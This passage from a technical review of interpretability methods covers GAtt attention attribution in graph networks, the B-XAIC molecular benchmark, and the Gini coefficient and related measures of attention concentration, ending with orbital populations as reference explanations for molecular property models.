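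This example uses the heavy atoms of ethanol and these invented weights. The methyl carbon's weights and the first-layer weights come from the earlier rollout example.

| Layer and receiving atom | Methyl carbon | Middle carbon | Oxygen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, methyl carbon | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Layer 1, middle carbon | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Layer 1, oxygen | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Layer 2, methyl carbon | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
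| Layer 2, middle carbon | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Layer 2, oxygen | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Let the methyl carbon be the target. The edge from the middle carbon to the methyl carbon has a weight of 0.6 in layer 1 and 0.8 in layer 2. The methyl carbon keeps 0.2 of its layer 1 result in layer 2, so the edge's score is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92. The edge from the oxygen to the middle carbon can affect the target only through layer 1, so its score is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

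| Edge | Average over layers | GAtt score for the methyl carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Middle carbon → methyl carbon | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Oxygen → middle carbon | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Methyl carbon → middle carbon | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Middle carbon → oxygen | 0.85 | 0 |

Averaging ranks the edge from the middle carbon to the oxygen first. That edge cannot affect the methyl carbon, because two layers are too few for information to travel to the oxygen and back to the methyl carbon.

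### How much GAtt improves on averaging

To test faithfulness, Shin and colleagues chose 100 random target nodes in each of seven networks of research papers or web pages. They set the attention score of one edge at a time to zero before the softmax and recorded how much the model's confidence in its prediction fell. The table gives the correlation between this fall and the edge's attribution for five of the networks. All the models have two layers and one head. GATv2 is Brody and colleagues' corrected version of the graph attention network.

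| Dataset | GAT, GAtt | GAT, averaging | GATv2, GAtt | GATv2, averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Citeseer | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Pubmed | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Arxiv | 0.78 | 0.08 | 0.05 | −0.06 |
| Cornell | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.02 |

For the original graph attention network, GAtt correlated well with the size of each edge's effect, while averaging correlated poorly. For GATv2, both correlations were low, but GAtt was still good at predicting which interventions would change the model's predicted class. On Cora, GAtt's AUROC for these predictions was 0.96, compared with 0.62 for averaging.

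The intervention may explain part of the weak result for GATv2. It sets an edge's score to zero before the softmax, which does not reduce the edge's weight to zero and can even raise it. If a node has two neighbours with scores of −1, each gets a weight of 0.50, and setting one score to zero raises that neighbour's weight to 0.73. Shin and colleagues chose this method to keep the weights normalised and avoid the unfamiliar inputs that come from deleting an edge, but it changes the weights of different edges by different amounts and in different directions.

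They also tested two partial versions of GAtt on the original network. Adding up an edge's weights over all its appearances, without the path multiplication, gave a correlation of 0.77 on Cora, so much of the improvement there came from counting appearances. The multiplication mattered more with three layers, where the paths are longer. On Pubmed, the correlation was 0.42 without it and 0.85 with it.

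The number of appearances depends on the graph's structure, not on the learned attention weights. A stricter control would use equal weights in the GAtt formula. If the scores remained nearly as faithful, most of the information would come from the graph's structure.

Shin and colleagues then used two artificial benchmarks with known answers. BA-Shapes attaches 80 five-node "houses" to a random graph of 300 nodes, and the edges of the houses are the reference. In Infection, the reference is the path from an infected node to the target. The table gives the AUROC for networks with three layers.

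| Method | GAT, BA-Shapes | GAT, Infection | GATv2, BA-Shapes | GATv2, Infection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAtt | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Averaged attention | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Saliency (plain gradient) | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| GNNExplainer (learned mask) | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| FastDnX (simpler stand-in model) | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.51 |

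The first two methods used the same weights, so the difference between them comes only from how they combine them. The poor result for attention in 2020 therefore does not necessarily mean that the weights contained little information. However, both benchmarks favour a method that emphasises edges near the target, because the relevant edges are usually nearby. In BA-Shapes, GAtt put most of its emphasis on the closest edges even within a house.

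### What would change with attention between all pairs

All of these GAtt results come from networks in which a node attends only to itself and its neighbours. Shin and colleagues left graph transformers out of their study. The formula would still work with unmasked attention matrices, but its output would be harder to use.

In an unmasked network, every atom is one step from every other atom, so for a molecule with 18 atoms the second level of the computation tree has 324 entries, whichever atom is the target. With two layers, a pair that ends at the target appears twice in the tree and every other pair appears once. The number of appearances therefore no longer reflects distance along the bonds, and any preference for nearby atoms has to come from the learned weights.

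Most of the scored pairs of atoms would also not be bonded. A reference that lists only the relevant bonds doesn't show whether a pair of atoms at opposite ends of a molecule matters. An experimenter would therefore have to combine the pair scores into atom scores first, and the method chosen could change the ranking.

The formula would also need a term for the residual connections, and another for message passing in a hybrid such as GraphGPS. Like rollout, GAtt leaves out the value vectors.

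### A molecular benchmark with known answers

Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk (2025), in *B-XAIC Dataset*, provide a larger test on real molecules. B-XAIC contains 50,000 molecules from ChEMBL, a public database of drug-like compounds, and has seven yes-or-no tasks:

- whether the molecule contains boron
- whether it contains phosphorus
- whether it contains a halogen
- whether it contains an indole, a benzene ring fused to a pyrrole ring
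- whether it contains any of 480 patterns known to cause false positives in drug screening, called PAINS
- whether it has more than four rings
- whether it has a ring of more than six atoms.

If a molecule contains the pattern, AUROC measures how well an attribution ranks the relevant atoms or bonds above the rest. If no part of the molecule is more relevant than any other, AUROC is undefined, so Proszewska and colleagues use a null-explanation score instead. This score is the share of molecules whose explanations have no outliers, which are values more than 1.5 interquartile ranges below the first quartile or above the third.

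The outlier rule does not depend on the scale of the scores, which makes very different methods comparable but gives some odd results. Scores of 1.000, 1.001, 1.002, 1.003 and 1.010 fail, although they are nearly equal. A ten-atom molecule with five scores of 0 and five of 1 passes, although half its atoms appear to matter and half do not. Proszewska and colleagues describe the score as a minimum requirement, but the first example suggests that even a reasonable explanation can fail it.

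The study tested 16 explanation methods on several graph networks, including the graph attention network. Attention weights were not among the methods, and none of the networks was a graph transformer. The main results come from GIN, a message-passing network without attention that was the most accurate overall. The table gives the averages over the seven tasks for atom scores.

| Method | AUROC, pattern present | Null-explanation score |
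|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation (gradient) | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| Saliency (gradient) | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| PGMExplainer (statistical model of dependencies) | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| SubgraphX (search for influential subgraphs) | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GNNExplainer (learned mask) | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| FastDnX (simpler stand-in model) | 0.69 | 0.12 |

The gradient methods were best at finding a pattern when there was one, but they often highlighted particular atoms when there wasn't. PGMExplainer and SubgraphX were weaker at finding patterns but better at not highlighting atoms when there was no pattern. It would be useful to test attention on the molecules without a pattern, because softmax weights always sum to one, whether or not anything relevant is present, and a molecule coloured by attention nearly always has a darkest atom.

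The graph attention network would be a poor choice for testing attention on some of the tasks. It detected single elements almost perfectly, but its macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged over the two classes) was only 67% for indoles and 61% for PAINS, compared with 98% and 92% for GIN. There is little reason to expect a model's attention to match the reference if the model has not learned the rule.

### When the model uses another route

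Even a model that gets every label right may not use the atoms the rule names. It could, for example, recognise a molecule with many rings partly by its size. An attribution that correctly reported this would score badly against the reference. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer, who created the Infection benchmark, warn against such comparisons in their 2021 paper *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*.

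Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues deliberately created such a case. They labelled molecules by the presence of one group, P, but made a second group, Q, appear alongside it more and more often in the training data. As the overlap grew, the models became worse at detecting P alone and better at detecting P and Q together. A faithful attribution should highlight both groups, although only P determined the labels. CAM and integrated gradients followed this shift most consistently. Scoring them against P alone would have penalized them for highlighting Q, which the models had learned to use.

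To check whether their models relied on the intended atoms, Proszewska and colleagues replaced those atoms with carbon and kept the old labels. The F1 score for boron fell from 99.8% to 0%, and the scores for phosphorus and halogens fell below 1%. This is strong evidence that the models used the right atoms in these three tasks. For PAINS the score fell less, from 94% to 40%, so the models still recognised many of the altered molecules. They may have used the remaining shape of the pattern or something elsewhere in the molecule.

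A second check measured the difference between the model and the rule more directly. For small molecules, Proszewska and colleagues calculated each atom's exact Shapley value in the trained GIN. This value is the average change in the model's output when the atom is added, taken over every possible order of adding the atoms. Unlike most explanation methods, which only approximate a model's behaviour, this calculation has no approximation error. The table compares the values with the atoms named in the rule.

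| Task | Average AUROC | Lowest AUROC for one molecule |
|---|---|---|
| Boron | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Phosphorus | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Halogen | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Indole | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| PAINS | 0.77 | 0.10 |
| Large ring | 0.76 | 0.54 |

On PAINS, a perfectly accurate account of how this model responds to removing atoms would therefore score only about 0.77. Saliency scored 0.79 on the same task in the main benchmark, though on different molecules. A score near 0.8 on PAINS could thus come from a good explanation of the model. The 0.77 figure depends on deleting atoms, which creates unfamiliar molecules, so other definitions of importance could give a different figure.

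Redundancy lowers the score in a similar way. Suppose a molecule has two chlorine atoms, and the model's prediction that it contains a halogen depends on only one of them. If an attribution gives that atom a score of 1 and every other atom 0, the first chlorine ranks above all the irrelevant atoms and the second ties with them, so the AUROC is 0.75. The attribution is exactly right about the model, but it loses points because the reference includes both chlorines.

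Scores can also vary between separately trained models. Musiał, Zieliński and Danel (2025), in *Fragment-Wise Interpretability in Graph Neural Networks via Molecule Decomposition and Contribution Analysis*, used B-XAIC with their own GIN models. Integrated gradients had an AUROC of 0.34 on the large-ring task, compared with 0.67 in Proszewska and colleagues' results. Different settings for integrated gradients could explain some of this gap, but the models may also have learned to detect large rings in different ways.

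These tests can measure two things, which the preprint *Towards Understanding Sensitive and Decisive Patterns in Explainable AI* (2024) calls sensitive and decisive patterns. A sensitive pattern relates to the model, and a decisive pattern relates to the task. Researchers present both as interpretations of a model and often confuse them. The study, which appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 as *Towards unveiling sensitive and decisive patterns in explainable AI*, compares how well post-hoc and self-interpretable methods detect each pattern. Post-hoc methods analyse a finished model, while self-interpretable methods build the explanation into the model. Attention usually counts as self-interpretable.

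The ranking claim is about the sensitive pattern, and the physical claim is about the decisive one. Shin and colleagues test GAtt against the sensitive pattern by intervening on single edges, and against the decisive pattern by measuring AUROC on BA-Shapes and Infection. A high score on one test does not imply a high score on the other. For example, a program that searched each molecule for halogens would score a perfect 1.00 on B-XAIC's halogen task without using the model.

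A match with the reference therefore supports the ranking claim only if separate evidence, such as the carbon substitution, shows that the model depends on the reference atoms. That evidence is strong for boron, phosphorus and halogens, so a method that misses those atoms has probably failed to explain the model. A mismatch on PAINS or large rings could come from either the method or the model.

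## Measuring the concentration of attention with the Gini coefficient

AUROC depends only on the order of the weights, so it can't measure how concentrated they are. Researchers have often judged concentration by eye. *GraphiT* (2021), for example, plots a graph transformer's attention on two mutagenic molecules and shows sparser weights after the first layer. With a single number, researchers can compare layers across thousands of molecules. Buterez and colleagues chose the Gini coefficient, which economists developed to compare inequality of income or wealth between countries.

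### Definition

For n values that are not negative, the coefficient compares every value with every other:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n Σᵢ xᵢ)

*Multi-Scale Harmonic Encoding for Feature-Wise Graph Message Passing* (2025) applies this version to importance scores for the nodes of a graph. An equivalent formula needs only one sum, with the values in ascending order:

G = Σᵢ (2i − n − 1)xᵢ / (n Σᵢ xᵢ)

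For the weights 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, three pairs differ by 0.6, and the double sum counts each pair twice, so it equals 3.6. Dividing by 2 × 4 × 1 gives a Gini coefficient of 0.45. The sorted formula multiplies the weights, from smallest to largest, by −3, −1, 1 and 3. The sum is −0.3 − 0.1 + 0.1 + 2.1 = 1.8, and 1.8/4 is again 0.45.

Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, also describe the coefficient as an area. With the atoms ordered from smallest weight to largest, a curve plots the cumulative share of the total weight against the cumulative share of atoms. If all the weights are equal, the curve is a straight diagonal line. Otherwise it falls below that diagonal, and G is twice the area between them.

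If one of four atoms has all the attention, G is 0.75, the maximum for four values. For n values the maximum is (n − 1)/n, so the usual description, in which a G of 1 means that one value holds everything, is only approximately right for small molecules. Two special cases help in checking later examples. If k of n atoms share the attention equally and the rest have none, G is 1 − k/n. If one atom has a weight w of at least 1/n and the others share the rest equally, G is w − 1/n.

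### Six criteria for a measure of sparsity

Hurley and Rickard call a set of values sparse when a few of them hold most of the total. They compared 15 measures of sparsity using six criteria, four of them from the economist Hugh Dalton's work on inequality. The table applies each criterion to the weights 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, which have a Gini coefficient of 0.45.

| Criterion | Change | Required effect | New Gini coefficient |
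|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood | Move 0.1 from the largest value to another | Decrease | 0.40 |
| Scaling | Double every value | None | 0.45 |
| Rising Tide | Add 0.1 to every value | Decrease | 0.32 |
| Cloning | Duplicate the whole list | None | 0.45 |
| Bill Gates | Raise the largest value from 0.7 to 7 | Increase | 0.71 |
| Babies | Add a value of 0 | Increase | 0.56 |

Only the Gini coefficient met all six criteria. The Hoyer measure, which compares the sum of the values with the square root of the sum of their squares, failed only Cloning. Hurley and Rickard acknowledge that Cloning is debatable for some applications. For attention, Cloning matters because molecules differ in size, and Babies matters because masks add zeros.

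### Entropy, top-k mass and the largest weight

The most common alternative is Shannon entropy. For weights p that sum to 1 it is

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

The entropy H is 0 when one atom has all the attention and ln n when all n atoms have equal weights, so low entropy means high concentration. Raising e to the power H gives an effective number of atoms. Weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.94, the same as about 2.6 equally weighted atoms.

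The two measures based on Shannon entropy (H) in Hurley and Rickard's comparison failed all six criteria, but ln n − H meets all six when applied to attention weights. Hurley and Rickard calculated entropy from squared or unnormalised values, using formulas that increase as the values become more even, whereas the criteria require a measure to decrease. Buratti, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers*, prefer the Gini coefficient for a more practical reason. It already lies between 0 and 1, so they could combine it directly with another score. Dividing entropy by ln n, as *LoopVL* (2026) does for a model that processes images and text, also gives a range from 0 to 1.

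Top-k attention mass is the share of all attention held by the largest weights, such as the top 10%. Wang, Campino and colleagues (2026) used it in *Decoding positive selection in Mycobacterium tuberculosis with phylogeny-guided graph attention models* to measure attention in a network that predicts whether a mutation is under positive selection. The nodes are 1,000 samples of tuberculosis bacteria, and edges join closely related samples. For a mutation linked to resistance to the antibiotic rifampicin, the top 10% of edges held 65.6% of the attention in the first layer.

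Part of that share could come from differences in how many neighbours each node has. Wang and colleagues ranked all the edges together, so the number of neighbours is a confounder, as it was in Hu and colleagues' edge-removal test. Suppose half the nodes in a graph have 2 neighbours and half have 18, and every node weights its neighbours equally. The top 10% of edges then hold 50% of the attention. Recalculating the top-k mass with equal weights on the same graph would show how much of the 65.6% comes from learned weights.

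The simplest measure is the largest weight, which Jain and Wallace used to group their texts. The next table compares the four measures using invented weights on ten atoms.

| Weights | Gini | Entropy | Largest weight | Top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten of 0.10 | 0 | 2.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| One of 0.50, nine of 0.056 | 0.40 | 1.79 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Six of 0.167, four of 0 | 0.40 | 1.79 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
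| One of 1, nine of 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The two middle rows have the same Gini coefficient and entropy, but one would appear as a single dark atom on a pale molecule and the other as six equally coloured atoms. A moderate Gini coefficient therefore does not mean that one atom dominates. The largest weight distinguishes the two cases but does not show how the rest of the attention is spread, so both it and the Gini coefficient are worth reporting.

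The Gini coefficient and entropy can also rank the concentration of two attention patterns differently. If five of ten atoms have weights of 0.2 and the other five have weights of 0, the Gini coefficient is 0.50 and the entropy is 1.61. If one atom has a weight of 0.59 and the other nine share the rest equally, the Gini coefficient is 0.49 and the entropy is 1.58. The first pattern has the higher Gini coefficient, which indicates more concentration, but also the higher entropy, which indicates less.

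### Whether masked entries count

Suppose a mask lets an atom attend to only 4 of 20 atoms, and the atom gives each of them a weight of 0.25. The Gini coefficient of the four permitted weights is 0. If the calculation also includes the zero weights of the 16 masked atoms, the coefficient is 0.8. This value comes entirely from the mask, so a network that had learned nothing could produce it.

If m of n entries are permitted, the two results are related by

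G(all) = 1 − (m/n)(1 − G(permitted))

The choice can reverse a comparison between layers. In both rows of the table below, the largest weight is 0.7 and the other permitted weights are equal.

| Layer | Permitted entries only | All 20 entries |
|---|---|---|
| Masked, 4 of 20 permitted | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| Unmasked | 0.65 | 0.65 |

If the Gini coefficient includes the masked zeros, the masked layer is more concentrated than the unmasked one, and excluding them reverses the order. The QM9 models that Buterez and colleagues analysed have six masked layers followed by an unmasked one, so a change in the coefficient at the unmasked layer could come partly from removing the mask.

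Zeros can also come from padding. To process several molecules together, software often enlarges each attention matrix to fit the largest molecule in the batch, and edge-set attention uses masks of this size. If an analysis includes the padding, a molecule's Gini coefficient will depend on which other molecules were in its batch.

Leaving out the forbidden entries solves most of the problem, but the coefficient's maximum is still lower for atoms with few neighbours. The maximum is 0.5 for an atom that can attend only to itself and one neighbour, compared with 0.95 for an atom in an unmasked layer with 20 atoms. A fair comparison between layers would also report the maximum under each mask.

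### Averaging heads and combining rows

Suppose one head in a layer attends only to the first of four atoms and another attends only to the second. Each head has a Gini coefficient of 0.75. Averaging their attention weights gives 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, which has a coefficient of 0.5. If four heads each attend to a different atom, their average is uniform and its coefficient is 0.

Buterez and colleagues averaged the attention weights over heads before calculating the Gini coefficient. This can never give a higher result than calculating a coefficient for each head and then averaging the coefficients. A low value could therefore mean either that every head spreads its attention widely or that focused heads attend to different bonds. Calculating a coefficient for each head would distinguish these cases.

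An analyst can also reduce an attention matrix to one number by calculating a coefficient for each row and averaging the results, by treating the whole matrix as one list, or by adding up each column to find how much attention each atom receives and calculating the coefficient of those totals. *MAGIC* (2026), which uses attention to detect false statements by models that process images and text, treats each head's matrix as one list. The table compares the three methods for four atoms.

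| Attention pattern | Average of rows | Whole matrix | Column totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every atom attends only to itself | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Every atom attends only to the first atom | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Two atoms attend equally to all four, two only to themselves | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.25 |

The methods differ most on the first pattern, an identity matrix, because its column totals are all equal. The Gini coefficient of a row measures how selective an atom is when it gathers information, while the column totals show whether the atoms select the same sources. A picture that colours each atom by the attention it receives shows the column totals, so it could be uniform even when the average row coefficient is high.

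The order of averaging can differ even within one paper. *LoopVL* calculates entropy for each query and then averages the results, but it averages attention over queries before calculating the Gini coefficient. If queries concentrate on different parts of an image, the Gini coefficient will be low even though the entropy indicates concentrated attention.

### Molecules of different size

The maximum of G, (n − 1)/n, is 0.67 for the three heavy atoms of ethanol and 0.94 for a molecule with 18 atoms. Multiplying G by n/(n − 1) makes the maximum always 1. Henderson, Clevert and Montanari use this corrected version in *Improving Molecular Graph Neural Network Explainability with Orthonormalization and Induced Sparsity* (2021) to make a network's output weights sparse. The corrected version no longer satisfies Cloning, because the weights 1 and 0 score 1 but the duplicated list 1, 0, 1 and 0 scores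 0.67.

The corrected Gini coefficient still depends on molecule size, and this effect is larger than the one the correction removes. Suppose a functional group of three atoms receives all the attention in equal shares. The Gini coefficient is 0.50 in a molecule with 6 atoms and 0.83 in one with 18, or 0.60 and 0.88 after the correction. The entropy is 1.10 in both molecules, which corresponds to equal attention on three atoms. The Gini coefficient reflects the fraction of the molecule that receives the attention, while entropy without normalisation reflects the number of atoms that receive it. A chemist who wants to know whether a network attends to one functional group would probably find the number of atoms more useful.

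Softmax creates a size effect in the opposite direction. Suppose that, in every molecule, a head scores one atom 3 higher than each of the others.

| Number of atoms | Largest weight | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| 18 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| 151 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

The head prefers the atom equally strongly in all three molecules, but the many small weights on other atoms add up. Average concentration might therefore differ between a dataset of small molecules and one of peptides only because of molecule size. The peptides in Chakraborty and Minary's experiments had 151 atoms on average. Comparing two properties on the same molecules avoids this problem because the number of atoms stays the same. For different molecules, it is safest to compare those of equal size or to plot the coefficient against the number of atoms.

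### Reordering the weights

The Gini coefficient does not depend on which atom receives which weight. The weights 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have a coefficient of 0.45 whether the 0.7 falls on an oxygen atom or on a methyl carbon. Hurley and Rickard reasonably treat this as a basic requirement for any measure of sparsity, but it means that no value of the coefficient can show that attention falls on the right atoms. A HOMO model that attended strongly to the wrong end of every molecule would have the same distribution of coefficients as one that attended just as strongly to the atoms where the orbital lies.

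The Gini coefficient measures how concentrated attention is, but not whether it falls on the right nodes or edges. Entropy, top-k mass and the largest weight share this limitation. AUROC has the opposite limitation because it measures how well the weights rank the nodes or edges in a reference explanation above the others, regardless of how concentrated the weights are. The Gini coefficient and AUROC can therefore complement each other when a reference explanation is available.

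The coefficient also ignores the value vectors, so attention can be concentrated on an input that contributes little to the output. *Contribution Weights* reports that in the language model LLaMA-3.1-8B, the first token of a text received an average of 71% of the attention but contributed only 14% of the output, once the calculation included the lengths and directions of the vectors. The table gives the average entropy for the same model.

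| Quantity | All tokens | Without the first token |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 1.21 | 2.61 |
| Contributions | 1.79 | 2.27 |

Attention is more concentrated than the contributions when the first token is included, but less concentrated when it is excluded. A single token that receives much of the attention can account for most of the apparent concentration. The few reference nodes that received most of the attention in El and colleagues' unrestricted models could have the same effect in graphs, so the coefficient is worth recalculating without such nodes.

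Researchers disagree on whether concentration is desirable. Buratti and colleagues associate it with focused, meaningful heads. *Can an Easy-to-Hard Curriculum Make Reasoning Emerge in Small Language Models?* (2025) counts a lower Gini coefficient as an improvement, and its new training method reduced the average from 0.863 to 0.860 in GPT-2. Experiments are needed to determine whether concentrated attention is a better explanation.

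### Sparse attention in text classifiers

Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) investigated this question in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* by replacing softmax, which turns a network's scores into weights, with sparsemax. Sparsemax finds the set of non-negative weights summing to 1 that is closest to the scores, and many of those weights can be zero. For the scores 0, 1 and 2, softmax gives 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, while sparsemax gives 0, 0 and 1, which raises the Gini coefficient from 0.38 to 0.67.

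They trained BiLSTMs and small transformers with two single-head layers on three of the text datasets that Jain and Wallace used. They compared the attention weights with the gradient for each word and, separately, with the gradient for each internal vector that enters the attention layer. The table gives the average rank correlation (Kendall's τ).

| Model and dataset | Words, softmax | Words, sparsemax | Vectors, softmax | Vectors, sparsemax |
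|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, IMDb | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| BiLSTM, 20 Newsgroups | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| BiLSTM, SST | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Transformer, IMDb | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Transformer, 20 Newsgroups | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Transformer, SST | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

Sparse attention usually agreed better with the importance of the internal vectors. Some of this improvement is automatic, because a vector with a weight of zero cannot affect the layer's output. Agreement with the importance of the words, which readers of attention maps want to know, fell in four of the six cases and rose clearly only for the BiLSTM on SST. When Meister and colleagues instead measured importance by deleting words, three correlations rose and three fell, all by less than 0.1.

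They also used a version of sparsemax with an adjustable parameter. On IMDb, the correlation between attention and the importance of words tended to fall as this parameter made attention sparser. They attribute this to each internal vector containing information from many words, so a few important vectors do not correspond to a few important words. To measure this mixing, they used normalised entropy to calculate how evenly the words influence each vector. The averages were between 0.46 and 0.93, where 1 means every word has equal influence.

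Two other interpretations by Meister and colleagues fit their results less well. They suggest that sparse attention may encourage more mixing, but the average entropy was lower with sparsemax in five of the six cases. They also write that word importance became more evenly spread as attention became sparser, but the correlations they report between sparsity and the entropy of word importance are all negative, from −0.41 to −0.94, which means that importance became more concentrated.

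The experiments therefore show no consistent benefit from sparse attention, but they do not show that it does harm. Meister and colleagues call the analysis preliminary and mention that Treviso and Martins (2020) found sparse attention helpful using a different measure of explanation quality. The difference between words and internal vectors is the most relevant finding for graph transformers. The later layers of a graph transformer also attend to vectors that contain information from several atoms, so a high Gini coefficient there indicates at best that a few vectors are important.

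### Later tests on transformers

Buratti and colleagues tested the Gini coefficient itself, using transformers that classify images. They calculated it for each head from the whole attention matrix and built relevance maps from selected heads. To score a map, they inserted or removed pixels in order of relevance and recorded how the model's output changed. The rank correlation with this score was 0.39 for a head's Gini coefficient and 0.37 for its concentration as measured by entropy. The next table shows how the score changed when they used a quarter of the heads instead of all of them.

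| Heads used | Ranked by Gini | Ranked by entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Most concentrated quarter | +0.264 | +0.252 |
| Second quarter | +0.057 | +0.044 |
| Third quarter | −0.025 | +0.026 |
| Least concentrated quarter | −0.091 | −0.038 |

In these models, concentrated heads gave more faithful maps on average, but the results varied widely. With the Gini ranking, the standard deviation for the most concentrated quarter was 0.21, almost as large as the improvement.

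The full method weights heads by their Gini coefficients and by a measure based on gradients, giving the two equal influence, and it scored 0.45 on a set of ImageNet photographs. The score fell to 0.33 with only the Gini coefficient and to 0.35 with only the gradient measure. Even the Gini-only version multiplied the attention weights by gradients and vector lengths at a later step. The experiment supports using concentration to choose heads for a gradient-based method, but it does not show that the raw weights of a concentrated head are a faithful explanation. Chakraborty and Minary found no such advantage for concentrated heads on peptides.

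Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, took a different approach and made the attention of trained language models sparse. They added a gate to each pair of tokens that is either open or closed, then trained the model to open as few gates as possible while keeping its prediction error close to the original. GPT-2 needed only 0.22% of its connections and the larger OLMo-7B needed 0.44%. Closed gates block information completely, unlike the tiny softmax weights in Pruthi and colleagues' models. (Many tokens in the sparse GPT-2 attend to nothing at all. The Gini coefficient is undefined for them, because its formula divides by the total weight.)

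To measure interpretability, Draye and colleagues searched for the smallest set of components that accounts for 90% of a model's preference for the correct answer. They replaced the activity of all the other components with zeros or average values. The sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads than the originals, and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections. On a task of copying a sequence of letters, the number of heads fell from 61 to 9.

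This is better evidence for sparse attention than Meister and colleagues found, but it concerns a different kind of explanation. A smaller set of components is easier to study, but this does not show that the most-attended token has the largest effect. The additional training also changes the model, so the simpler explanation may not apply to the original. Draye and colleagues caution against treating sparse circuits as complete explanations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, says the method makes attention patterns interpretable and lists the need for fine-tuning as its main limitation.

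The closest test on molecules is still Bismuth's comparison of GraphGPS and GRIT, in which the model with more concentrated attention depended less on its most-attended atom. Because the two models differ in many other ways, a stronger test would use one model, calculate the Gini coefficient for each molecule, and check whether blocking the most-attended atom harms the prediction more when the coefficient is high. The test should account for how much attention blocking removes, since the most-attended atom usually holds a larger share when attention is concentrated.

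## Molecular orbitals and other physical quantities as references

The Gini coefficient cannot show whether attention falls on the right atoms, so a researcher also needs an independent way to identify them. In B-XAIC, the labelling rule does this. No such rule exists for a HOMO energy, but the quantum-chemical calculation that produces the energy also produces the orbital, and the share of the orbital's density on each atom can serve as the reference.

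### Orbitals and their populations

A molecular orbital is a function that describes one electron in a molecule. Its square gives the probability of finding the electron at each point in space. Every orbital has an energy and holds at most two electrons. In most stable organic molecules, the electrons fill the orbitals in pairs from the lowest energy upwards. The highest occupied molecular orbital is called the HOMO, and the lowest unoccupied one is called the LUMO. As Klassen and von Rudorff (2026) explain in *Orbital-weighted learning for transition metal complexes*, the negative of the HOMO energy approximates the energy needed to remove an electron. The negative of the LUMO energy indicates how easily the molecule accepts one.

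Quantum-chemistry programs build each orbital as a sum of basis functions, each centred on an atom:

ψ = Σ_μ c_μ φ_μ

The coefficient c_μ sets how much the basis function φ_μ contributes. The overlap S_μν measures how far two basis functions occupy the same space. It is 1 for a function with itself and close to 0 for functions on distant atoms. The orbital population of atom A is

p_A = Σ_μ Σ_ν c_μ S_μν c_ν

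where μ runs over the basis functions on atom A and ν over all the basis functions in the molecule. The populations of all the atoms sum to 1, as attention weights do.

For example, suppose two atoms have one basis function each, with coefficients of 0.8 and 0.406 and an overlap of 0.3. The first atom's own term is 0.8² = 0.64, and the second's is 0.406² = 0.16. Each atom also gets 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.406 = 0.10 from the overlap, so the populations are 0.74 and 0.26.

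### Why a density can be a reference for an energy

Suppose a small change to the molecule raises the energy of an electron on atom A by v_A. First-order perturbation theory gives the resulting change in the orbital's energy:

Δε ≈ Σ_A p_A v_A

The population of an atom is the sensitivity of the orbital energy to a local change at that atom. If an atom has 36% of the orbital, the orbital energy shifts by 36% of the change. The formula is "first-order" because it ignores how the orbital itself adjusts, which matters little when the change is small.

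If a network predicted the HOMO energy correctly after every small change of this kind, its predictions would have to change in the same proportions. This constrains the network's predictions but not how it distributes attention. The constraint is also looser in practice, because molecules in a training set differ by whole atoms rather than by small changes.

### Butadiene, a molecule with a spread-out HOMO

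Butadiene has a chain of four carbon atoms with double bonds at both ends. The Hückel model, a simple theory of such molecules, gives each carbon one basis function and sets the overlap between different carbons to zero. An electron on any carbon has energy α, and neighbouring carbons have a negative coupling β. The orbital energies are the eigenvalues of a 4 × 4 matrix with α on the diagonal and β between neighbours. They are α + 1.618β, α + 0.618β, α − 0.618β and α − 1.618β. Four electrons fill the two lowest orbitals, so the HOMO energy is α + 0.618β. With no overlap, each population is the square of a coefficient.

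| | Carbon 1 | Carbon 2 | Carbon 3 | Carbon 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HOMO coefficient | 0.60 | 0.37 | −0.37 | −0.60 |
| HOMO population | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.36 |

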